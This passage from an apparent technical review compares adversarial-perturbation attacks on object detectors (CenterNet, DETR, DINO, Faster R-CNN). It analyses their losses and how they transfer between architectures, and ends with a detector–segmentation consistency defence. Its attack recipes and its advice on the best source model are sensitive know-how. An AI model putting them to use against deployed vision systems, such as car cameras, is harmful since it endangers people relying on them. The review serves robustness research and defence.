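| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 60.9 | 69.4 | 90.5 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.2 | 26.9 | 99.8 |
| YOLOv5, BDD100K | 0.2 | 24.4 | 98.3 |

The ablation tests the spatial weight by itself, which UEA's doesn't. On Faster R-CNN with COCO images, the success rate was 26.3% with no weights, 29.0% with only the spatial weight, 32.0% with only the class weight and 42.1% with both. The spatial weight helps much more once the attacker has selected the right channels. On YOLOv5, with a budget of 8, the rate rose only from 90.9% to 96.1%, because the unweighted loss already worked well.

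All of these are white-box results. Zhang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern for many images, and applied them to 200 new COCO images. The patterns succeeded on 42.6% of attempts against Faster R-CNN and 78.8% against YOLOv5. The paper calls this "generalization", but each pattern was tested on the detector it was computed for, so the results show transfer between images, not between models.

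### Confining the change to objects in aerial images

Objects may fill only a small part of an aerial photograph, so Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argued in *FFA* that changing the background wastes effort. Their attack, Foreground Feature Approximation, changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the source detector reports with a confidence above 0.75.

The attacker superimposes ten training images to make a "hybrid" picture without any recognisable object. For each box, the attacker cuts out the same region of the attacked image and of the hybrid, runs both through the backbone's early layers, and reduces the difference between the two sets of features. The attacker measures this difference with KL divergence, which is usually used to compare probability distributions. Two smaller terms in the loss make the detector's boxes and classes wrong and keep the pixel changes small. For a targeted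 attack, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hybrid with a picture of the class they wanted the detector to report, resized to fit each box.

They tested seven detectors on 1,500 images from DOTA, an aerial dataset, using each detector as the source. The results below are for perturbations generated using Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector that draws rotated boxes. LGP, the attack from *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, also favours changes on objects, while TOG can change any pixel.

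| Attack | Oriented R-CNN (source) | Gliding Vertex | RoI Transformer | ReDet | S²A-Net | Rotated RetinaNet | Rotated FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| TOG | 11.8 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 26.3 |
| LGP | 4.1 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 35.3 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| FFA | 3.3 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 19.8 |

Oriented R-CNN was by far the best source model. Over all 42 pairs of different source and target models, mAP after the attack averaged 38.9 with FFA, 42.3 with LGP and 47.5 with TOG. FFA beat LGP on every pair, but usually by only a few points.

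Zhu and colleagues list ResNet-50 as the backbone of all seven detectors, so their results, like UEA's, mainly concern transfer between detector types. ReDet is a partial exception because it uses a modified ResNet-50 designed to respond consistently when objects rotate. Perturbations from Oriented R-CNN, Gliding Vertex, RoI Transformer and S²A-Net were least effective against ReDet, and perturbations made on ReDet transferred worst of all.

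The targeted version transferred less well. When it used Oriented R-CNN to get planes labeled as basketball courts, it lowered the plane scores of five other detectors from around 90 to between 34.3 and 45.8. LGP lowered them to between 35.9 and 48.7.

FFA has no fixed perturbation budget, which complicates these comparisons. On Oriented R-CNN, 50 steps of FFA gave an mAP of 3.3 with a visibility score of 0.85. After 100 steps, the perturbation was much less visible, at 0.12, but the mAP had risen to 6.8. LGP gave an mAP of 4.1 with a visibility score of 0.22, so FFA's lead on this detector depends on a more visible perturbation. The paper's ablation adds the three loss terms one by one but doesn't test a version of the attack that can change the background.

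### Steering by fine detail

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) also aims to avoid wasting changes on the background, but it has no map of object positions. For each object, it picks the predicted boxes that overlap the object best, and separately the best-overlapping boxes with the correct label. One loss pulls both corners of these boxes to the top-left corner of the image. Another lowers the correct class's score and raises the background's. Both are output losses in this report's terms, although the paper calls the detector's outputs "features".

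The third loss concerns the image itself. A wavelet transform separates the image into coarse and fine detail, and the attacker keeps the coarse part stable while changing the fine part as much as possible. As a simplified example, adding 6 to one of two neighbouring pixels and subtracting 6 from the other leaves their average unchanged but changes their difference by 12, which this loss rewards. Adding 6 to both changes only the average, which it penalises.

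Only the choice of boxes ties Zhou and colleagues' attack to objects. They argue that disturbing fine detail focuses the attack on objects, because detectors recognise objects by their fine detail. But the loss covers the whole image, and grass and gravel are full of fine detail too.

NumbOD is a very strong white-box attack. With a budget of 8, it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 50.98 to 0.38, compared with 3.96 for PGD, 3.36 for DAG and 1.49 for LGP. It lowered Deformable DETR's from 60.79 to 1.69. VFNet, a one-stage model, was the most resistant of the nine detectors, and its mAP fell from 51.31 to 5.49. In the ablation, every version with a part missing did worse than the full attack.

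Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model and didn't test transfer. Favouring fine detail might even hurt transfer, because a target model that shrinks its input averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +6 and −6 would cancel.

### Does keeping to the objects help?

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* gives the most direct evidence on limiting perturbations to the pixels of objects. Masking out all changes to the background raised Oriented R-CNN's mAP from 10.0 to 54.4 under PGD and from 4.0 to 19.0 under LGP. The paper describes the mask as destroying perturbations that the attack had learned, which suggests that the mask was applied after optimisation. Optimising only inside the objects from the start would probably work better.

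Restricting a feature attack to an object's box will probably weaken it, because features on the object also depend on its surroundings. In VGG-16, each position in the later of the two layers that UEA attacks depends on a square of 76 by 76 pixels. A distant pedestrian whose box measures 20 by 50 pixels fills only 17% of that square, so an attack restricted to the box could not change the other 83%.

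LGP uses a softer restriction. It penalises changes to pixels, but reduces the penalty near the centre of each object. In its final version, the reduction applies only to objects that the detector still finds. The table shows the effect of each refinement. FID measures how far the attacked images differ from the clean ones, so a higher value suggests a more visible change.

| Penalty on pixel changes | Faster R-CNN, mAP | FID | Oriented R-CNN, mAP | FID |
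|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 2.8 | 1.12 | 11.5 | 0.177 |
| Lower near objects | 1.8 | 1.57 | 5.7 | 0.195 |
| Lower near objects still detected | 1.5 | 1.96 | 4.0 | 0.268 |

Steering the attack towards objects made it stronger here, but also more visible. The reduction lowers the total penalty, which lets the attack make larger changes, and this alone could explain the gain. When the researchers removed the restriction altogether and clipped the perturbation in the usual way, mAP fell to 1.1 and the image quality score rose from 40.7 to 42.3 decibels. Judging by the numbers, this test was on Faster R-CNN. If so, the unrestricted attack was stronger and, by that measure, less visible.

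These are all white-box tests, and none of the papers measures transfer with and without the restriction. The closest comparison is between LGP and two attacks that can change the whole image, DAG and TOG, at roughly equal image quality and with Faster R-CNN as the source. LGP lowered the average score of four other detectors from 57.0 to 21.4, while DAG lowered it to 20.7 and TOG to 32.9. LGP transferred much better than TOG and about as well as DAG, so the choice of loss seems to matter more than the restriction. On the aerial images, LGP and FFA both transferred better than TOG and were less visible in most cases, but their losses also differ from TOG's.

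Limiting which pixels an attack changes can make the attack harder to see but usually weakens it, and there is no good evidence that it improves transfer. Weighting the loss looks more promising. It clearly helped TFA on its source model, but its effect on transfer is also untested.

Concentrating the damage could backfire if the target model relies on a different part of the image. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found this problem in targeted attacks on classifiers. One attack, meant to make models classify an image as a marmoset, concentrated on the lower part of a flower crown. It failed on all three target models, which relied on other regions to identify a marmoset. The paper proposes planting copies of the target class all over the image.

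The risk is probably smaller for an attacker who wants to hide a car, since any detector that finds the car has to use evidence on or near it. If the attacker instead wants detectors to report a dog that isn't there, the image has no such fixed position, and a second detector might need to see different features in a different place. *Corrupting Attention* also relies on object positions when it disrupts a transformer's attention at the tokens that correspond to objects. Zhang and colleagues left black-box attacks with TFA to future work.

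## Attacks on detectors that have no region proposals

DAG and R-AP both depend on region proposals. On a detector without an RPN, R-AP has nothing to optimise and DAG needs some other list of boxes to mislabel. The attacker also loses the RPN as a single component whose failure breaks the whole detector. The remaining options are to optimise a loss on the final output, feature maps or attention, or to transfer a perturbation made on a different model.

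### Detectors that mark object centres

Anchor-free detectors such as CenterNet use neither proposals nor preset boxes. For each class, CenterNet outputs a heat map, which is a coarse grid of scores between 0 and 1. In the street photograph, the "car" map peaks at the centre of the car, and the detector reads the size of the box at the same position.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*, attacked detectors that have no region proposals, such as CenterNet, by targeting every heatmap position with a score above 0.1. This includes many positions that could become peaks later. When the attack made the detector misclassify only the existing peaks, CenterNet could still detect the object. Sometimes a position next to the old peak became the new peak and gave almost the same box. In a picture of a person, new peaks appeared in the middle of the upper and lower halves of the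 body. DAG had the same problem when its proposals were too sparse, and the remedy was similar.

The attack treats all objects of a class together. With P_j for the targeted positions of class C_j, f(x′, p) for the scores at position p, and CE for the cross-entropy loss, one step is

$$r_j = \nabla_x \sum_{p\in P_j} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x',p),\, C_j\big), \qquad x' \leftarrow x' + \frac{\epsilon}{M}\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{\lVert r_j\rVert_\infty}\Big)$$

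where M is the maximum number of steps. Dividing each class's gradient by its largest value keeps twelve cars from crowding out a single pedestrian, although a nearby pedestrian can still crowd out a distant one. As in DAG, positions drop out once the detector gets them wrong.

This dense version changes nearly every pixel slightly, while a sparse version changes few pixels by larger amounts. The paper reports that the sparse version changes 0.2% to 0.7% of pixels on average, but lists 2% to 12% for its example images. Both versions use an output loss, since the heat maps are the detector's class predictions.

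Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on CenterNets with two backbones, ResNet-18 and DLA-34, and saved the images as JPEG files before testing transfer. These are the mAP scores on COCO, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Perturbation from | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, DLA-34 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | CornerNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18, dense | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
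| ResNet-18, sparse | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| DLA-34, dense | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DLA-34, sparse | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Transfer depends more on the source model than on the target. Dense perturbations from DLA-34 cut every other detector's score by about two thirds, including that of CornerNet, which detects corners instead of centres and has a different backbone. Those from ResNet-18 cut the ResNet-101 model's score by only a quarter, so sharing a backbone family again helped little. Liao and colleagues suggest that DLA-34 is the better source because its heat maps are more concentrated on the objects, but they checked this on a single image.

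Transfer was weaker on PASCAL VOC. The dense DLA-34 perturbations lowered a Faster R-CNN from 0.71 to 0.53 and an SSD from 0.77 to 0.67, and the sparse ones lowered them to 0.44 and 0.62. So an attacker can do moderate damage to a two-stage detector even if the source model has no RPN. YOLOv8x, the effective source model in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, is also anchor-free.

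The paper's comparison with DAG mostly tests whether the attacks survive JPEG compression. DAG's source detector scored 0.05 on its images without compression and 0.60 with it, so the compressed images were very unlikely to work on other detectors.

### How a detection transformer reads an image

DETR's backbone turns the street photograph into a grid of about 600 positions. The numbers at each position form a token, and the encoder updates every token using the others. From token t, a layer computes a query vector q_t, and from every token s it computes a key k_s and a value v_s, all with learned matrices. Then

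$$Z_{ts} = \frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_u e^{Z_{tu}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The logits Z can be any numbers. The softmax turns each row of them into attention weights A, which are positive and add up to 1. The output o_t is a weighted average of the values, which the layer adds to the token's existing features. A token on the car's door might put most of its weight on other parts of the car. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", and DETR has six encoder layers.

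The decoder's object queries then read the encoder's output through the same kind of attention, so every detection depends on that output.

Comparing all tokens with one another is expensive. DINO, a later detector that has nothing to do with the DINO and DINOv2 foundation models, uses deformable attention instead. Each token reads from only K places:

$$o_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{tk}\; v(p_t + \Delta p_{tk})$$

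Here p_t is the token's reference position and v(·) is the value at a point on the feature map. The offsets Δp and the weights A come from the token's own features, without comparing tokens. K is small, so the token on the door reads a few chosen points instead of all 600.

### Transfer within the DETR family

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) tested four of the original DETRs in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*. Two have a ResNet-50 backbone and two have a ResNet-101. One model in each pair, marked DC5, has a finer feature map. The authors attacked them with FGSM, PGD, C&W (which looks for the smallest change that causes an error) and a new attack that also uses the losses of the intermediate decoder layers. All four attacks use output losses as defined here for detectors, including the losses from the intermediate layers.

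Their transfer rate is the target's loss in average precision divided by the source's loss, so multiplying the rate by the source's loss gives the target's loss in points. The table shows results for ten steps of PGD on COCO images, with a limit of 10 grey levels and the smaller of two step sizes.

| Target | Clean | Attacked directly | Attacked through the ResNet-50 DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 43.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
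| ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 44.9 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

Perturbations computed on a different DETR model do about as much damage as those computed on the target itself. In the first row, the transferred perturbation does slightly more damage than the direct attack, so PGD can't have found a near-optimal perturbation for that model.

The same perturbations had a transfer rate of 54.8% on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which Nazeri and colleagues call limited. That rate corresponds to a loss of about 18 points. Detectors of this kind usually score 37 to 40 on COCO, so this one lost a little under half its score, while the ResNet-101 DETR lost 79%. In this experiment, changing the detector type reduced the damage more than changing the depth of the ResNet did. The output-loss attack of Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, by contrast, transferred almost fully from Faster R-CNN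 to other models with the same backbone, but those models were all convolutional.

The transfer rate also makes FGSM look more effective than it is. FGSM removed only 8.5 points from Faster R-CNN, half as many as PGD, while C&W removed 21. FGSM's transfer rate of 66.9% is higher than PGD's because FGSM removed only 12.7 points from its source detector. Nazeri and colleagues nevertheless suggest that FGSM may have benefits for black-box attacks.

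They also found better transfer to Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a driving dataset, where PGD's rate from the same source was 77.6%. The retrained Faster R-CNN had more points to lose there, because its clean score was 55.3 and the DETR's was 37.8. It lost 47% of its score, about the same share as on COCO.

### Learning where to put the perturbation

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced AFOG. The "attention" in its name is a map of pixel weights that belongs to the attack, not the attention inside the detector. The attacked image is

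$$x' = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x + A \odot P\big)$$

where P is a perturbation that starts at random, A is the map, which starts at 1 everywhere, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. At each step the attacker moves P by the sign of its gradient and A by its normalised gradient, so as to raise the errors in the boxes and classes. The paper calls these "feature losses", but they are output losses.

AFOG learns its weights during the attack, whereas UEA fixes them in advance from region proposals. In one picture of a boat, AFOG's weight map started on the main objects and later spread to the sky.

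The map A can only make some pixels change faster than others. A smaller change at one pixel doesn't allow a larger one elsewhere, because the limit of 8 applies to each pixel separately. Suppose P is 6 at a pixel on the boat and at one in the sky, and A becomes 1.5 on the boat and 0.5 in the sky. The products are 9 and 3, and the projection cuts the 9 to 8. AFOG still altered about 97% of the pixels, by an average of 4.4 grey levels. Even so, the map improved the attack by 15% on average across the detectors, and by 31% on the detector where it helped most.

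With a budget of 8 and ten steps, AFOG lowered a ResNet-50 DETR from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP and a DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3. The AFOG-V variant, which pushes the detector to report no objects, was stronger on 11 of the 12 transformers and lowered the DINO model to 2.4 mAP. All of these are white-box results.

Yahn and colleagues also looked at DETR's attention during the attack. In a picture of an elephant, a token on the animal at first attended to the rest of its body, but by the eighth step it no longer did. When AFOG failed, usually on the main subject of the picture, tokens on the object still attended to the rest of it.

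### Attacking the encoder's attention directly

In August 2026, *Corrupting Attention* made this side effect the objective. Earlier attacks on attention had mostly used visible patches that draw the other tokens' attention to themselves. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) is a patch attack on detectors. *Corrupting Attention* uses no patch and changes each pixel by at most 8 grey levels.

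The attacker first runs the clean image through the detector and keeps the detections with a confidence above 0.5. The tokens inside those boxes are the object tokens, 𝒪. For each object token, the attacker records the row of logits in the last encoder layer and computes a corrupted version Z*, which stays fixed. PGD then starts from a random perturbation and takes ten steps of 2 grey levels to lower

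$$J = \frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal O|\,S}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(Z^{h}_{ts}(x') - Z^{*h}_{ts}\big)^2$$

over H heads and S tokens. The detector's classes and boxes play no part in this loss, except to select the tokens at the start.

There are four ways to compute the corrupted row. Suppose a token on the car attends to only four tokens, two on the car, one on the road and one in the sky, with logits (3, 2, 1, 0). Each value is a single number that measures how car-like the token is: 10, 8, 2 and 0.

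| Target | Logits | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 8.5 |
| Dispersion | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Re-ranking | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Permutation (one example) | (1, 0, 3, 2) | 0.09, 0.03, 0.64, 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Peak-suppression | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 | 0.9 |

Dispersion sets all logits to zero, so the token averages all the values equally. Re-ranking subtracts each logit from the largest one, which reverses their order. Permutation shuffles the logits. Peak-suppression gives the largest logit to the token that had the smallest and lowers all the others to the minimum. The table shows the case where the attacker reaches the target exactly and does not change the values. In practice, PGD only approaches the target, and the same pixel changes also alter the values.

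The loss uses logits rather than softmax weights because, with 600 tokens, nearly all the weights are close to zero both before and after the attack. A squared error on the weights therefore depends almost entirely on the few large ones, while a squared error on the logits depends on every token. With dispersion, DETR's mAP was 7.96 when the attack used weights and 0.97 when it used logits.

For DINO, the attacker applies the same four operations to the K logits that produce each token's sampling weights. The loss doesn't include the offsets, which determine where each token samples.

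### How strong the attack is with full access

These are the white-box results on COCO for each of the four targets:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak-suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

The best target leaves DETR at 0.97, compared with 4.1 for AFOG, and DINO-Swin-L at 1.44, compared with 7.3.

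Dispersion and re-ranking do almost equally well on DETR, probably because they have nearly the same effect there. Suppose 20 of the 600 tokens lie on the car and have a logit of 5, while the rest have 0. The car tokens get 84% of the attention on the clean image. Dispersion cuts this to 3% and re-ranking to almost nothing, so both attacks shift nearly all the attention to the background. In DINO, each token attends to only a few points. If these all lie near the car, averaging them evenly does limited harm, whereas re-ranking gives the most weight to the point that originally had the least. That would explain why dispersion is weaker than re-ranking on DINO.

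*Corrupting Attention* presents 7.3 as the best earlier result on DINO-Swin-L, but it leaves out AFOG-V. The two papers used the same budget and number of steps, and including AFOG-V changes the comparison.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
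| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion is clearly the strongest attack on the two DETRs, but AFOG-V, which uses an ordinary output loss, beats it on all six DINO models. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, 1.44 to 2.4, but the paper doesn't report re-ranking results for the other five DINO models. So the attention loss is a very good white-box objective for DETR's dense attention, and about as good as a well-chosen output loss for deformable attention.

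### Perturbations from other source models

Yahn and colleagues collected published results for attacks computed on other models, and *Corrupting Attention* reprints most of them. All the attacks below had a budget of 16. Each was computed on a convolutional detector, except for GALD, which uses a vision transformer trained for classification.

| Attack | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
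| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| DAG | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAD | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| R-AP | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GALD | 20.6 | |
| GHFD | 12.7 | 42.3 |

Both papers' tables also list GARSDC as a surrogate attack that leaves DETR at 6.0. But in their text, Yahn and colleagues describe it as an attack on the victim itself that can take over 3,000 iterations, so the 6.0 isn't evidence of transfer.

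Under these attacks, DINO-Swin-L kept at least three quarters of its score, while DETR lost about a third of its score to DAG and 70% to GHFD. *Corrupting Attention* says that the attacks leave DETR largely intact, which is a fair description of DINO-Swin-L but too strong for DETR. The paper also cites a study by Nazeri and colleagues as evidence that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to DETRs, but the 2024 version of that study measured only transfer from DETRs to convolutional detectors.

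How well an attack transfers can depend heavily on which detector is the source and which is the target. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested visible patches that hide pedestrians. Patches made on a deformable DETR fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO detectors fooled the deformable DETR between 16% and 62% of the time. This suggests that a transformer can be a better source than target, although patches aren't small perturbations. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, likewise found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors such as DINO.

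The GHFD result is the most interesting one for the shared-feature hypothesis. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector*, designed GHFD to disrupt a detector's intermediate features for objects of different sizes. It took 29 points from DETR, compared with 14 for DAG and 17 for R-AP, so a feature loss seems to transfer from a Faster R-CNN to a DETR better than a loss on proposals does. UEA weakens this argument somewhat, because it also has a feature loss and did no better than DAG. The feature-diversity attack, computed on a classifier, left a DETR at 14.8 with the same budget, so the source model doesn't have to be a detector.

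### What attention attacks add to the shared-feature hypothesis

*Corrupting Attention* contains one transfer experiment, between DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Source and target | Target's clean score | AFOG | Attention loss (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

The attention loss removed 75% of DINO's score and 71% of DETR's. This is strong transfer for a budget of 8, but well short of the white-box results.

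A row of DETR's attention has hundreds of logits, while a row of DINO's has only a handful, computed differently, so a perturbation can't transfer by changing the same attention weights in both. It must damage something both detectors compute, most likely their backbone features. To that extent, the result supports the hypothesis. But AFOG's output loss transferred nearly as well from DINO to DETR, with a gap of less than one point. The gap from DETR to DINO was larger, at 5.6 points, though it comes from a single pair of models.

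The attention loss may be just a form of feature loss. DETR's first encoder layer computes its logits from the backbone's features and the position codes, using learned query and key matrices, so an attacker can change those logits only by changing the backbone's features. Dispersion on that layer alone reduced DETR to 3.60 mAP, slightly below AFOG's 4.1, while attacking the last layer reduced it to 0.97.

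*Corrupting Attention* concludes from the success of all four targets that the weakness lies in the attention itself. Their success does show that the exact corruption hardly matters on DETR, but any of them could work by damaging the token features. One could check this by running the perturbed image through the detector with the clean image's attention weights. If the objects reappeared, the attention would be to blame rather than the features. The paper doesn't include this test, or the equally useful one of attacking the same layer with a plain feature-distance loss, using the same budget and steps.

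It also does not test a target with another backbone or a convolutional detector. Running the ResNet-50 DETR's perturbations on DINO-Swin-L would show whether they still work when the backbone changes. Running them on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN would show whether they work only on targets that have a transformer.

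## How well perturbations carry between architectures and tasks

Papers that propose a new attack usually test it on a handful of targets, many of which share the source model's backbone. That makes it hard to tell whether a perturbation transferred because of the backbone, the detector type or the task. In the August 2026 study cited in the first section, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit attacked 11 models one at a time and tested every perturbation on all 11. Their results make it much easier to compare these explanations.

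### Eleven models, each both source and target

Six of the eleven models are detectors. Three are Faster R-CNNs, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Swin-T backbones, and three are RetinaNets, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and PVT backbones. The other five do instance segmentation. Two are Mask R-CNNs and two are GCNets, with one of each pair using ResNet-50 and the other ResNet-101, and the fifth is a Mask2Former with Swin-T. Swin-T and PVT are transformers. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 16 on 1,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K.

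The table converts the results into the percentage of clean mAP that each target lost. Columns are sources and rows are targets. F is Faster R-CNN, R is RetinaNet, M is Mask R-CNN and M2F is Mask2Former, while 50 and 101 refer to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

| Target | F-50 | F-101 | F-Swin | R-50 | R-101 | R-PVT | M-50 | M-101 | M2F-Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-50 | 99 | 81 | 39 | 99 | 88 | 61 | 71 | 70 | 18 |
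| F-101 | 75 | 99 | 39 | 89 | 97 | 57 | 52 | 79 | 17 |
| F-Swin | 47 | 48 | 95 | 64 | 62 | 53 | 35 | 42 | 30 |
| R-50 | 92 | 85 | 41 | 100 | 91 | 64 | 75 | 74 | 20 |
| R-101 | 74 | 92 | 39 | 91 | 100 | 59 | 52 | 81 | 17 |
| R-PVT | 57 | 56 | 38 | 75 | 70 | 100 | 39 | 50 | 17 |
| M-50 | 92 | 87 | 49 | 97 | 87 | 64 | 100 | 92 | 32 |
| M-101 | 80 | 91 | 50 | 88 | 93 | 61 | 79 | 100 | 35 |
| M2F-Swin | 55 | 57 | 66 | 65 | 63 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 87 |

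The table leaves out the GCNets because their results stay within 6 points of those for the Mask R-CNN with the same backbone. Averaging over all 110 pairs of different models, GCNets included, gives a clear ranking:

| Backbones of source and target | Pairs | Average share of mAP lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same ResNet | 24 | 88% |
| ResNets of different depth | 32 | 79% |
| ResNet to transformer | 24 | 53% |
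| Transformer to ResNet | 24 | 44% |
| Transformer to transformer | 6 | 43% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the architecture, and this is clearly right for the ResNets. They used an output loss, the sum of the classification and box errors, so a shared backbone helps transfer even without a feature loss.

A feature loss therefore has little room to improve transfer when the source and target use the same ResNet backbone, so any large advantage would have to come from pairs with different backbones.

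Changing the task matters less, though perturbations transfer better from detection to segmentation than the reverse. When both models have the same ResNet, perturbations from a detector remove 93% of a segmentation model's score on average, nearly as much as the 95% they remove from the other type of detector. In the opposite direction, the average is 75%. The segmentation models may be easier to break. BDD100K has 70,000 training images for detection but only 7,000 for instance segmentation, and a perturbation from the Swin-T Faster R-CNN also does more damage to the ResNet segmentation models (47% to 50%) than to the ResNet detectors (39% to 41%).

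These results are for a large budget. Chen and colleagues also varied the budget for one pair, with the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN as the source and the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN as the target. At a budget of 8, the source lost 86% of its score and the target 69%. At a budget of 4, they lost 38% and 32%, respectively.

### Where the backbone explains less

The Swin-T Faster R-CNN and Mask2Former share a backbone, but perturbations don't transfer between them the way they do between ResNets. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN lower Mask2Former's mAP from 21.0 to 7.1. That is the largest drop from any other model, but perturbations made on a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 lower it almost as much, to 7.3. Perturbations made on Mask2Former lower Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 31.8 to 22.4, a smaller drop than from any other source.

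Much of this is due to Mask2Former being a poor source. Perturbations made on it remove 30% of the Swin-T Faster R-CNN's score, but only 17% to 20% of the score of the other five detectors. The attack was also weakest on Mask2Former itself, where it left 2.8 mAP, compared with 1.5 or less on every other model. Perhaps PGD works poorly on Mask2Former's loss. The shared Swin-T does seem to help in both directions, but by roughly 10 to 20 points, much less than a shared ResNet does.

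The choice of source model matters a great deal, even among models with the same backbone. Perturbations made on three ResNet-50 models lower the Swin-T Faster R-CNN's score by 64% when the source is RetinaNet, 47% when it is Faster R-CNN and 35% when it is Mask R-CNN. Sharing a detector type does not seem to help much, since Faster R-CNN is not the best source of the three. Averaged over all ten other models, the reduction ranges from 26% with Mask2Former as the source to 85% with the ResNet-50 RetinaNet. A RetinaNet is therefore a good source for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, at least on these driving images.

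The experiment can't separate the effect of a backbone's architecture from the effect of its weights. Chen and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and didn't vary their pretraining, so two ResNet-50s may have similar weights as well as the same architecture.

Nguyen and colleagues were more sceptical about backbones after evaluating seven detectors on 500 COCO images. They found that perturbations from a source with the target's backbone don't necessarily do much damage. Four of the detectors (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR) have a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations from one of these lowered another's score by 9.9% on average, compared with 7.9% for perturbations from the three detectors with other backbones.

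But the attack was too weak to settle the question. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD, which Cai, Tan and Asif introduced in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023). EBAD is designed to give one chosen object a wrong label, so it barely affects mAP. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, random noise of the same size lowered the same four detectors' scores by 4% to 6%. DETR's score fell by 8.0% under the attack computed on DETR itself and by 8.8% under the one computed on RetinaNet.

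DETR was the only ResNet-50 target for which a shared backbone gave no advantage. This fits the earlier finding, which *Corrupting Attention* also cites, that perturbations transfer well between DETR variants but much less well from them to Faster R-CNN.

### Catching an attack by comparing two models

Chen and colleagues ran these tests to develop a defence. A car could run a detector and a segmentation model on the same camera image and raise an alarm if they disagree. Two detections match if their boxes overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5 and their labels are the same. With m matches, N_det objects from the detector and N_seg from the segmentation model, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching rates:

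$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}} = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}} = \frac{m}{N_{\text{det}}},\quad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{m}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

Suppose the detector finds ten objects in a clean street photograph, the segmentation model finds eight, and seven match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. After an attack, the detector might report 40 objects and the segmentation model 20, with three matches. The score would then drop to 0.1. The system flags any image whose score is below a chosen threshold.

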